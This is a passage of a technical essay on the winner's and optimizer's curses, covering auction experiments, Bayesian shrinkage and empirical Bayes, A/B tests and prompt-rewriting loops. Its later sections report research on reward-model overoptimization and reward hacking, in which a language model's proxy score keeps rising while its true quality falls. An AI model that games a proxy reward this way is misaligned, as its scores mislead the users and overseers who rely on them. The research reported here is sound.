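About 41% of the inexperienced bidders went bankrupt. Bidders with some experience had learned how much to bid against three rivals without learning why that amount worked. They did well in small groups, but in larger groups they raised their bids when they should have lowered them slightly.

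Kagel and Levin found further evidence of overestimation when they announced the lowest private estimate before bidding. If people bid correctly, this information should make them bid more on average, because it reduces their uncertainty. It did so in small groups. In large groups, theory predicted that the announcement would raise the seller's revenue by $1.78 per auction, but it lowered revenue by $1.79, apparently because the most optimistic bidders reduced their estimates.

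Hansen and Lott objected that bidders could not lose more than the cash they started with, so gambling might have been rational. Kagel and Levin replied that nearly all the bidders had enough cash to make such gambles unprofitable. Gambling should also have been more common in small groups, where bidders did better. Other researchers found similar overbidding after almost eliminating bankruptcies.

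### Do experienced companies fall for it?

Many economists doubted that oil companies would make the same expensive mistake year after year. Kagel notes that a company might complain about the winner's curse for a simpler reason, which is to get its rivals to bid less. The history of the 1971 paper gives this suspicion some support. Capen told AAPG Explorer that some managers and lawyers at his company did not want to share its bidding strategy, while the researchers saw obvious advantages in publishing it. The head of research recognized the researchers' plan to publish as "legalized collusion".

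However, an incentive to publicize the curse does not show that it was invented, and collusion does not explain the earlier bids well. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that most companies would have gained by bidding less, whereas if they had been colluding to hold bids down, each could have gained by bidding more.

Experience does not reliably protect people from the winner's curse in the laboratory. Thaler describes an experiment in which managers from construction firms, who regularly bid for contracts, did no better than students. The experimenters thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked for building contracts but did not transfer to an unfamiliar auction. This would explain how companies can avoid the curse in their own business without understanding it in general.

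The evidence from actual lease sales is more favourable to the companies. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding* (1986) compared two regions. In the one where tract values were very uncertain, individual companies bid less when there were more bidders, other things being equal, as a company that understood the curse might. The study found no such relationship in the other, where companies had bid before and owned similar tracts.

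Part of the disagreement is over what "winner's curse" means. Kagel complains that many theorists use it for the difference between what a prize seems to be worth before the auction and what it is worth given that one has won, even if bidders allow for that difference fully. Experimenters usually mean the losses of bidders who fail to allow for it. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter found that the difference was large but saw little sign of such losses among most of the large oil companies. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that the whole industry ignored the problem, but Texaco shows that a large company can keep overbidding for years.

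### Bidding less or staying out

Bidders can also correct too much. After the sale that strained the budget of Capen's employer, then called Atlantic, several departments tried to fix the problem without telling one another. The geologists lowered their estimates of the chance of finding oil, the geophysicists lowered their estimates of the size of the targets, and Campbell took off about another 30%. At the next sale, Capen recalled, "our bids were so low we didn't buy anything."

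Sometimes the right decision is not to bid at all. Thaler describes a problem by Samuelson and Bazerman in which a company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its present owners, with every value equally likely. The owners know the value but the buyer does not, and the company would be worth 50% more to the buyer. Most people offer between $50 and $75. But the owners accept an offer of $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. Its average value is then $30 to them and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. Any accepted offer above zero loses a quarter of its amount on average. In another experiment, 69 students each made 20 offers and saw the result each time, and only five learned to offer $1 or less.

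Oil companies can face a milder form of this problem. Hendricks, Porter and Tan show that fear of the winner's curse can stop every company from bidding on a tract, even if at least one would want it after seeing all the estimates.

A company should still prefer the more promising of two tracts if they sell for the same price and attract the same number of bidders. Suppose it has forecasts of $20 million for one tract and $10 million for another, and there are five bidders for each. If it wins the first, that tract is worth $10.9 million on average. If it wins the second, the same calculation gives $4.8 million, so both forecasts are about twice as high as they should be. The second tract might be the better target if it attracted fewer rivals or sold for much less. Even if the first is the better target, the company should bid less than $10.9 million for it and stay out if the seller's minimum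 price is higher than that.

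## How shrinking toward a prior corrects the forecast

The manager with ten projects needs only one correction, unlike a bidder in an auction. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, requires a prior for the true values and a description of the estimates' accuracy. The chooser combines these with the estimates using Bayes' rule, then ranks the options by their posterior means. With the firm's records, the manager could read the posterior means off the bottom row of a table. If true values and noise are both normally distributed, a short formula gives the posterior means.

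### The formula for normal distributions

Suppose the prior has mean m and standard deviation τ, and the noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value μ, given an estimate V, is proportional to the prior density of μ times the density of V given μ:

exp(−(μ − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)² / 2σ²)

The combined exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior distribution is also normal, and its mean is the value of μ at which the product peaks. At the peak, the derivative of the exponent is zero:

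(m − μ)/τ² + (V − μ)/σ² = 0

Solving for μ gives the posterior mean:

**posterior mean = m + k(V − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)**

Here k is the shrinkage factor, the fraction of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that the chooser should keep. If projects have a prior mean of $10 million, and the prior and the noise both have a standard deviation of $5 million, then k is 0.5 and a forecast of $20 million shrinks to $15 million. If the noise has a standard deviation of $10 million, k falls to 0.2 and the same forecast shrinks to $12 million. The true value can still differ from the posterior mean, with a standard deviation of σ√k, or about $3.5 million in the first case.

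Suppose there are ten options with a prior mean of zero, and the prior and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1. The variances add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of ten normal values is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Its posterior mean is half of that, 1.09 on average, which is also the average true value of the chosen option. Shrinking the estimate to its posterior mean therefore removes the expected disappointment of 1.09 that comes from believing the raw estimate.

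Someone who could see the true values would pick an option worth 1.54 on average. The noise therefore lowers the average value of the chosen option by 0.45, and correcting the forecast does not recover any of that loss.

### Why the correction survives selection

If the prior and the noise model are right, choosing the highest of ten posterior means does not favour the ones that are too high, and the proof is short. This answers a reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* who objected that adjusting the estimates only produces a new batch of estimates, so the chooser faces "the same problem all over again".

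Write **V** for the full list of observed estimates. Suppose the chooser follows some rule for picking an option from that list.

1. Once **V** is known, the rule settles which option the chooser picks.
2. Given **V**, the expected true value of that option is its posterior mean, because that is what "posterior mean" means.
3. This holds for every possible **V**, so it also holds on average. The chosen option's true value averages the same as its posterior mean.

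The proof does not require normal distributions, equal noise or independent errors, and it works for any rule that uses only the estimates. The table applies four rules to the ten options above.

| Option chosen | Average estimate | Average posterior mean and true value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 2.18 | **1.09** |
| Second-highest estimate | 1.42 | **0.71** |
| Drawn by lot | 0 | **0** |
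| Lowest estimate | −2.18 | **−1.09** |

The firm's records give an example without normal distributions. If the manager repeatedly draws ten proposals from those records and picks the one with the highest forecast, that forecast averages $23.7 million. The posterior means of the chosen projects average $16.3 million, and so do their true values, so shrinking the forecasts a second time would make them too low.

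Journals that favour statistically significant results apply another selection rule. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) analyses how this rule affects published estimates. If a real effect is as large as the standard error of the study measuring it, only about 17% of such studies reach significance at the usual 5% level, and by the paper's formula those studies exaggerate the effect by a factor of about two and a half on average. The exaggeration grows as the significance threshold becomes stricter, but when the estimates are shrunk using a correct normal prior centred on zero, the error in their size disappears instead. Statisticians often describe shrinkage as a way to reduce variance by accepting some bias, but van Zwet and Cator stress that it is also needed to reduce the bias from focusing on interesting results.

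The proof's second condition, that the selection rule uses only the estimates used to compute the posterior mean, is easy to break. The auction bidders broke it, because whether a company won depended on rivals' estimates that it had not seen. Mudd and colleagues simulated a case closer to the manager's, in which a company launches a new feature only if the feature appears to raise both clicks and revenue, and an analyst then shrinks the revenue estimate without considering the clicks. If the true effects on clicks and revenue tend to go together, a good result for clicks is further evidence that revenue rose, so ordinary shrinkage shrinks the revenue estimate too much.

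### Dawid's paradox

Suppose two analysts each report on a project with an estimate of 2, using the same prior and noise as in the ten-option example. One chose a project at random, and the other chose the one with the highest estimate out of ten. By Bayes' rule, both projects have a posterior mean of 1, although many statisticians would say that only the second analyst needs to correct for selection.

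The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this conflict in 1994. Senn (2008) called the analysis "penetrating but also rather disturbing", because Bayesian inference seems to ignore something that obviously matters.

Mudd and colleagues prove that Bayes' rule needs no adjustment for selection. Suppose analysts see only estimates that pass some test. The joint density of true values and estimates must then be divided by the probability of passing, and so must the overall density of the estimates. The posterior density is the joint density divided by the overall density, so the probability of passing cancels.

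The first analyst also has to shrink the estimate, which resolves much of the paradox. Even among projects chosen at random, those with an estimate of 2 have an average true value of 1. Selection makes high estimates more common, but it does not change the average true value of projects with an estimate of 2. Dawid's argument therefore shows that a chooser with the right prior needs no extra correction for selection, but it gives no reason to trust the raw estimate.

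Senn (2013) replies in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox* with an example of ten treatments and a standard prior fixed in advance. Under this prior, results for nine of the treatments give no information about the tenth. Senn proposes a hierarchical model, which treats the prior as uncertain and uses all the results to help determine it. The other nine results then affect the estimate for the tenth, which partly restores the intuition that selection should matter.

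For example, suppose the prior still has a standard deviation of 1, but the chooser has no idea of its mean and must learn it from the ten estimates. If they average zero, an option with an estimate of 2 shrinks halfway to zero, giving 1. If they average 1.5, it shrinks halfway to 1.5, giving 1.75. Someone who hears only that the option had the highest of the ten estimates also learns something, because the other nine must be lower and the prior mean is probably lower too. Senn finds it disturbing that the answer depends so much on how one sets up the prior, though he does not conclude that the Bayesian approach is wrong.

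Mudd and colleagues also reply, drawing on later research, that Dawid's argument covers only some kinds of selection. It applies if a company tests many different changes, launches those that pass a fixed test, and estimates the effect of each, but not if the company tests one change many times and keeps only the tests that passed.

Suppose a company runs 400 tests of a change that has no effect. It keeps only the tests with estimates more than 1.645 noise standard deviations above zero. About 20 tests pass, and their estimates average 2.06 noise standard deviations. An analyst who treats these as 20 ordinary tests will think the average is very precise. With a prior standard deviation equal to the noise in one test, the shrinkage factor is 20/21, so the estimate falls only to 1.96. The evidence that the change does nothing is in the 380 tests the company left out. The analyst has to include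 them or model how they were removed.

### Estimating the prior from the options

Another commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* said that it was not obvious what prior to use. If there are many similar options, the estimates themselves can supply one. The prior mean is the average estimate. The estimates vary both because the true values differ and because of noise, so if the noise variance is the same for every option, the prior variance is roughly the variance of the estimates minus the noise variance. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. A hierarchical model also allows for uncertainty in the fitted prior.

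Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, applied empirical Bayes to experiments on Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. In eight rounds, they tested new versions of the chatbot's instructions on users and adopted the version with the largest measured gain in the share of users who came back the next day. They excluded versions that failed safety checks and kept the existing instructions if no version did better, which happened once.

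They fitted the prior to all 19 versions tested, including the losers. It had a mean gain of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%, while the average standard error of a measurement was 3.05%. In the eighth round, the winner had a measured gain of 6.53% with a standard error of 3.07%. The correction is:

- shrinkage factor = 1.88² / (1.88² + 3.07²) = 0.27
- corrected gain = 1.02 + 0.27 × (6.53 − 1.02) = 2.5%

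Compounded over all eight rounds, the measured gains come to 29.4% and the corrected gains to 13.2%. Over the same period, the share of all users who came back the next day rose by 13.7%, but other parts of the app were also changing, so Zhu and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation.

The prior was fitted to the rejected versions as well as the seven that were adopted. Selection had already inflated the adopted versions' average measured gain of 3.8%, so a prior fitted only to them would have shrunk the estimates toward a figure that was too high.

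The calculation assumes a normal prior. Tweedie's formula, which Zhu and colleagues also describe, works for any prior as long as the noise is normal with a known standard deviation σ. Let f(V) be the density of all the estimates, including those of the options nobody chose. It is an average of normal curves, one centred on each possible true value μ. Differentiating such a curve with respect to V multiplies it by (μ − V)/σ². The slope of f divided by f is therefore the average of (μ − V)/σ² among options with the estimate V. Rearranging gives:

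**posterior mean = V + σ² × (slope of log f at V)**

The formula does not include the prior, because the density of the estimates already contains the information needed. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and about twice as many options have estimates near 1.5 as near 2.5. The logarithm of the density falls by about 0.69 between those points, so an option with an estimate of 2 has an expected true value of about 1.31. High estimates shrink because options become rarer as estimates rise. The chooser needs the slope of the log density at the highest estimates, where it is hard to measure because there are few options.

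### A test on 167 repeated experiments

Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage, which Mudd and colleagues developed at Meta, fits a prior to past experiments, then adjusts it for each new one. Ordinary shrinkage uses the same prior variance, τ², for every experiment. The hybrid method sets the prior mean at zero and the prior variance at (V² + τ²)/4, so an unusually large estimate produces a wider prior. The table shows the effect when τ and σ are both 1.

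| Raw estimate | After ordinary shrinkage | After hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

The hybrid method leaves the largest estimates almost unchanged. This makes sense if a few product changes really have very large effects, but it would be a mistake if very large estimates usually came from very large errors.

Mudd and colleagues tested the method on 167 Meta experiments that the company had repeated with the same treatment on a new sample. They compared each estimate from the first experiment with the result of the second. The average absolute error was 1.280 thousandths for the raw estimates, 1.121 after ordinary shrinkage (12% lower) and 1.012 after hybrid shrinkage (21% lower). Because the repeat experiments were noisy too, even perfect estimates would have shown some error, so the real improvement was probably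 larger.

Shrinkage did not noticeably improve the intervals around the estimates. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd and colleagues reported that intervals meant to be right 90% of the time were right 92% of the time for the raw estimates and 91% for both kinds of shrinkage. The error figures cover all 167 experiments, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the winners.

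### The best correction depends on the aim

With only a few options, the estimated prior can be very unreliable. Suppose a firm tests two treatments and measures each average with a standard error of 1. The empirical Bayes method in *Valuing Winners* estimates the prior variance by subtracting 2 from the squared difference between the averages and halving the result, or uses zero if the result is negative. If the averages are 10 and 12, the estimated prior variance is (4 − 2)/2 = 1, the shrinkage factor is 0.5, and the winner's estimate falls from 12 to 11.5. If they are 10 and 11.4, the estimated prior variance is zero and both estimates move to their mean, 10.7. Even when the treatments are equally good, noise produces a positive estimate of the prior variance about a third of the time.

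Berman and colleagues compared this method with other corrections in simulations based on data from Optimizely, a company that runs online experiments for other firms. Each simulated experiment divided 5,700 visitors among two to ten versions of a web page, and each version had an 82% chance of having no effect. Different methods did best for different aims:

| Aim | Recommended method |
|---|---|
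| Predict the winner's value with the least bias | Cross-fitting |
| Predict the winner's value with the smallest mean squared error | Empirical Bayes |
| Give a reliable 95% interval | Empirical likelihood |
| Choose the best version | Uncorrected averages |

Cross-fitting had little bias, but splitting the data makes its predictions noisier. Mean squared error counts both noise and bias, so empirical Bayes could do better even though it was not always the least biased. Its advantage was clearest with few versions, while methods that estimate the bias by repeatedly resampling the data did better with more. Empirical likelihood, which Berman and colleagues adapted for this problem, builds an interval from the data without assuming a normal distribution.

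A formula in *Valuing Winners* gives the loss from using only half the data to choose. Suppose 50 people receive each of two treatments, and the true averages differ by half the standard deviation of individual outcomes. A firm that uses all the data picks the worse treatment 0.6% of the time, compared with 3.9% if it uses half.

Correcting an estimate for bias can also make a decision harder, because it often makes the estimate noisier. A firm that already has a good treatment may then be unable to tell whether switching to the winner of a new test is worthwhile.

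### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested shrinkage for both forecasting results and making decisions. They used Qwen language models, whose weights are public, to classify questions, classify messages from bank customers and solve school mathematics problems. In each round, a model received its current instructions and four examples of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instructions. Under the simplest rule, called greedy acceptance, the best-scoring version replaced the current instructions if it scored higher than they did on a small set of selection items. Hu and Tang estimated the true accuracy of the instructions using 600 items that played no part in selection.

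The four rewrites share an error because they were all scored against the same instructions on the same items. This error cancels when the rewrites are compared with each other, as it does with the plans for a single oil field, so Hu and Tang applied the shrinkage formula to each rewrite's advantage over the average of the four. They estimated the shrinkage factor from the loop's scores, without using the 600 held-out items.

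To check single choices, they took runs that had used 256 selection items, drew 16 of those items at random, and found which rewrite would have won on those 16. Before shrinkage, the winners' average measured advantage differed from the held-out result by 5.0 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced the gap to 0.6 points. The shrinkage factor for any one run was imprecise, so this is evidence that the correction works on average. Runs that use only 16 items throughout may also behave differently.

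#### Using the posterior mean to decide

The same theory gives a rule for when to adopt a rewrite. Suppose rewrites change accuracy by μ on average, their true effects have standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation e. If the errors are independent, the posterior mean of a rewrite's effect is positive only when the measured gain is above −μe²/s². In an earlier set of runs with the smaller model on question classification, rewrites after the first round lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. If the noise on 16 items has a standard deviation of 8 points, a rewrite should have to score about 12 points higher to be adopted. Each item is worth 6.25 points, so the rewrite would have to get two more items right, whereas greedy acceptance requires only one.

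Hu and Tang ran a version of this rule that allowed for the shared error. They wrote down their plan before the study began and ran each rule eight times in each of four settings. The table shows the results with 16 selection items.

| Setting | Real gain, greedy | Real gain, posterior mean | Harmful adoptions, greedy | Harmful adoptions, posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, smaller model | 13.7 | 12.4 | 4 of 22 | 1 of 12 |
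| Questions, larger model | 14.0 | 11.5 | 3 of 19 | 3 of 15 |
| Bank messages | −0.6 | 0.5 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| Mathematics | 1.5 | −4.3 | 7 of 16 | 9 of 15 |

On average, the posterior-mean rule scored 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above. The study therefore did not show that the rule was worse overall, but it also found no evidence that it was better. Two other cautious rules did not help either. One chose a rewrite on half the items, adopted it only if it also won on the other half, and scored 1.6 points below greedy acceptance. The other required a statistically significant improvement and missed most of the possible gain on question classification.

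The rule did badly in mathematics, where its prior came from a single earlier run. More generally, a rule that is best for one choice may not be best for a whole run. The theory assumes new selection items in every round, but the loop used the same 16 throughout. Instructions that won partly by luck on those items keep their inflated score, and every later rewrite has to beat it, so greedy acceptance may already be more cautious than it looks.

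Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, and some of their results fit it. When a rewrite replaced instructions that had already won on the same 16 items, its gain was overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicted for new items. They did not isolate lock-in as the cause. In one setting they drew new items each round, but this did not increase the final gain.

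#### Reporting the gain from a whole run

GEPA, an existing program that searches for better instructions, also needed a correction when Hu and Tang tested it. With 16 items for choosing between versions, GEPA's own scores showed an improvement of 38.8 points on question classification, but the real improvement was 19.2. On bank messages, the scores showed an improvement of 18.8 points, but the real one was 1.2.

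Hu and Tang tried to correct the reported gain in their own loops by shrinking the advantage of every rewrite the loop adopted. They compared the results over 151 runs that used 16 selection items, in which the real gain averaged 6.2 points.

| Way of estimating the gain | Average error | Typical size of error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Loop's own scores | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Loop's own scores after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
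| Scores on 64 new items | 0.0 | 5.7 |

Shrinkage removed almost all the average error, but partly because errors in different tasks cancelled out. It corrected too much on question classification, where the first rewrites were often real improvements, and too little on the other two tasks. Comparing rewrites with one another cannot reveal an error they all share, and such errors build up when a loop reuses its items. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 new items avoids this problem and takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop uses to choose between rewrites.

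## Equal noise leaves the highest estimate on top

Shrinkage lowers the manager's forecast for the leading project, but in many decisions it cannot change which project leads. The order of the options survives the correction if three conditions hold:

- the manager has the same prior for every option;
- every estimate equals the true value plus independent noise, with the same noise distribution for every option;
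- the noise is log-concave, which means that the logarithm of its probability density never curves upwards.

Under these conditions, the posterior mean never falls as the estimate rises. The option with the highest estimate therefore has the highest expected true value, or ties for it, however noisy the estimates are.

Vaeth (2025) notes in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* that normal, logistic, Laplace and uniform noise are all log-concave. The log-density of normal noise is an upside-down parabola, and that of Laplace noise is two straight lines that meet in a peak.

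### The proof for normal noise

If the prior is also normal, the shrinkage formula settles the matter, because the posterior mean is a straight line with a positive slope. But the result holds for any prior with normal noise. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight on a true value μ, given an estimate V, is the prior density times exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²). Expanding the square and dropping the factor that does not depend on μ leaves:

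weight of μ = prior density × exp(−μ²/2σ²) × exp(μV/σ²)

The estimate V appears only in the last factor, so differentiating the weight with respect to V multiplies it by μ/σ². The posterior mean is the integral of μ times the weight, divided by the integral of the weight. By the quotient rule, its slope is the posterior average of μ², minus the square of the posterior average of μ, all divided by σ². In other words:

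**slope of the posterior mean = posterior variance / noise variance**

With normal noise, the slope of the posterior mean as a function of the estimate is the posterior variance divided by the noise variance. A variance cannot be negative, so the posterior mean cannot fall as the estimate rises. If the prior and the noise are both normal with a standard deviation of $5 million, the posterior variance is 12.5 and the noise variance is 25, so the slope is 0.5, which is the shrinkage factor. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula in a study of how language models choose among their own answers.

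With other priors, the slope varies. Suppose 90% of projects are worth nothing and 10% are worth $10 million. The table shows a project's expected value, in millions of dollars, under normal noise with a standard deviation of $5 million and under Laplace noise whose density falls by a factor of e for every $5 million of error.

| Forecast | Expected value, normal noise | Expected value, Laplace noise |
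|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 4.5 |

With Laplace noise, a forecast above $10 million is no stronger evidence of a good project than a forecast of exactly $10 million, because an extra $5 million of error is equally improbable for a good project and a worthless one. The project with the highest forecast is still a best choice, but it may be tied with others.

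### The general case

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, wanted a model of financial markets in which good news about a company always raises its share price. He called one observation more favourable than another if it shifts the whole posterior distribution upwards, whatever the prior. He proved that this happens exactly when the observation favours higher true values over lower ones in every pairwise comparison. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property, and log-concave noise guarantees it in a weak form that allows ties:

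1. Take two possible true values, a and a higher one b. If the noise has density f, the likelihood of the estimate V is f(V − a) under the first and f(V − b) under the second.
2. As V rises, the logarithm of f(V − b)/f(V − a) changes at a rate equal to the slope of log f at V − b minus its slope at V − a. The error V − b is the smaller of the two, and the slope of a concave curve never increases from left to right. The difference is therefore zero or positive, and the likelihood ratio never falls.
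3. The posterior odds of b against a are the prior odds times this ratio. A higher estimate therefore never lowers the odds of a higher true value against a lower one.
4. This is true of every pair, so for any cut-off, a higher estimate never raises the probability that the true value lies below it. The posterior mean cannot fall.

A poor project needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same high forecast. With log-concave noise, each extra million dollars of error cuts the probability by at least as large a factor as the last, so a higher forecast never makes it more likely that the project is poor. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that additive noise has the monotone likelihood ratio property only if it is log-concave. Gui and colleagues prove that for any noise density that is not log-concave but meets mild smoothness conditions, some prior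 makes the posterior mean fall as the estimate rises.

### How little the chooser needs to know

The whole posterior distribution moves up with the estimate, so anyone who prefers higher true values to lower ones should be at least as happy with the top project as with any other. This includes a cautious manager who fears losses more than he values gains. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) gives a short proof that the posterior quantiles never fall as the estimate rises. A manager who ranked projects by a pessimistic figure, such as the value that each has a 95% chance of exceeding, would therefore find no better choice than the project with the highest forecast.

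The manager can find the best project without knowing the prior or the size of the noise, as long as both are the same for every project. The projects have the same order under every possible combination of prior and noise, so averaging over the combinations cannot change that order. The manager still needs a prior to work out how much the best project is worth.

A result that Bahadur published in 1950 needs no prior. Gu and Koenker (2020) explain in *Invidious Comparisons* that Bahadur considered normal estimates with equal noise and rules that distinguish the options only by their estimates. Among these rules, always taking the highest estimate gives the smallest average shortfall from the best option, whatever the true values are. Some procedures first test whether the options differ and spread the choice over several of them if the test finds no significant difference. Bahadur's result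 shows that such procedures are inadmissible, meaning another rule never does worse and sometimes does better.

The best available choice can still be unlikely to be the best option. Gu and Koenker consider selecting the top tenth of a large group, such as teachers or hospitals, when normally distributed noise is about as large as the real differences. Even for someone who knew the exact distributions, the chance that a selected member belongs in the top tenth might be little better than even.

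### The cost of choosing lower down

Someone who practises mild optimization might distrust the highest estimate and pick at random from the top three. The table shows how much worse this does in the earlier example of ten options, where the prior mean is zero and the prior and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1.

| Choice | Average estimate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 2.18 | **1.09** |
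| Random pick from the top three | 1.51 | **0.75** |
| Random pick from the top five | 1.04 | **0.52** |
| Random pick from all ten | 0 | **0** |

Picking from the top three instead of taking the highest estimate gives up 0.34 standard deviations of value, or 31% of the possible gain from using the forecasts. If the prior mean is $10 million and the standard deviations of the prior and the noise are both $5 million, the average value of the chosen project falls from $15.4 million to $13.8 million.

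Restraint reduces the expected disappointment from 1.09 to 0.75 for a manager who believes the raw estimates. Choosing at random among all ten would remove it, but the manager would then gain nothing from the forecasts.

With normal distributions, picking at random from the top three instead of taking the highest estimate loses the same share of the gain however noisy the estimates are. The average true value of an option at a given rank, measured from the prior mean, is τ√k times the average position of that rank among standard normal draws. More noise lowers k, which scales down every row of the table by the same factor. If the noise is three times as large as the prior standard deviation, the highest estimate yields 0.49 and a random pick from the top three yields 0.34. The manager still loses 31%, although the absolute loss is now only 0.15. The smaller loss matters if the manager has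 some other reason to avoid the top option, but noise alone does not make a random pick better than taking the highest estimate.

### Regressional Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind it. The simplest is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a proxy also selects for its difference from the goal. The paper uses the same model of it as this section, in which the proxy equals the goal plus normal noise.

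They consider someone who accepts every option whose proxy score is above a threshold. With standard deviations of 1 and a prior mean of zero, the accepted options have an average true value of 0.56 if the threshold is 0, 1.32 if it is 2 and 1.75 if it is 3. The average proxy score is twice as high in each case. A stricter threshold therefore raises the average true value but also widens the gap between it and the average proxy score. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise note that, in their model, options above a high threshold have higher expected true values than the rest.

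They also write that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided". This is true of the loss from sometimes missing the best option, but a chooser with the right prior can avoid the overestimate by using the posterior mean as the proxy.

### A score that rose while quality fell

Researchers can use this result to test whether noise alone explains a failure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used it in an early experiment at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are programs trained to score a language model's answers as people would. Because human judgments were expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these judgments to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

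They then optimized answers against a proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the proxy and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. Under this formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The gold score reached a higher peak with larger proxies.

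One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, and its gold score was 0.48. Of 100 answers, the top one described a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, the top answer was a pothole. Its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, which suggests that the gold model was also imperfect. Averages over many questions were much smoother.

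#### What noise alone would predict

Gao and colleagues compared these results with a model in which the proxy score P equals the gold score X plus independent noise Z, and both X and Z are normal. Let k = Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). The relationship between gold and proxy follows in three steps:

1. The covariance of X and P is Var(X), because Z is independent of X. The covariance of X − kP with P is therefore Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero.
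2. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so knowing P does not change the average of X − kP. That average stays at E[X] − k(E[X] + E[Z]).
3. Adding kP back gives the expected gold score for an observed proxy score p:

**E[X | P = p] = E[X] + k(p − E[X] − E[Z])**

This is the shrinkage formula, adjusted for noise whose average is not zero. Gao and colleagues also show that it holds approximately for noise of any shape if the noise stays within a narrow enough range.

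The formula gives a rising straight line, so if regressional Goodhart were the only problem, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. The gold score fell, so Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise violated their assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was at work. They mainly suspected that the search had found answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

The general theorem strengthens this inference because it holds for any distribution of gold scores and any log-concave noise. It also applies to best-of-n sampling, where Gui and colleagues prove that a larger n can lower the average true reward only if answers with higher proxy scores are worse on average somewhere along the scale. Such a decline is therefore evidence against equal, independent, log-concave noise, but it does not show which condition failed.

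Gao and colleagues attributed part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart. They calculated that retraining the reward model during optimization would delay the decline but leave this part of the gap unchanged, assuming α and β stayed the same in each round.

### What later experiments found

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar deterioration in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. It also reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model, in methods that use one, slows the deterioration, though each round helps less.

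In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. In one run, the writing model's rating from a separate gold-standard judge peaked at 803 points on a chess-style scale and fell to 501 by the end. The gold-standard judge was again a trained model, and it agreed with readers' votes on 79% of a test set of human-written stories. Larger training judges generally produced better writing models.

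Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With more comparisons, the highest gold score that each proxy could reach rose ever more slowly. It grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues liken the task to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to the manager's problem.

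The decline is far from universal. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of them, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as accurate, on average, as the answers overall. The six exceptions all involved writing computer code. With one of those reward models, accuracy peaked when choosing the highest-scoring of two answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing from 32. With three others, choosing between just two answers already reduced accuracy. A decline could still appear in the other 59 combinations with more than 32 answers per question.

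### What the lower forecast still changes

Even when the highest forecast stays on top, the correction matters for deciding what price to pay, how much to stake and whether to check further. Suppose again that projects have a prior mean of $10 million and that the prior and the noise are both normal with a standard deviation of $5 million.

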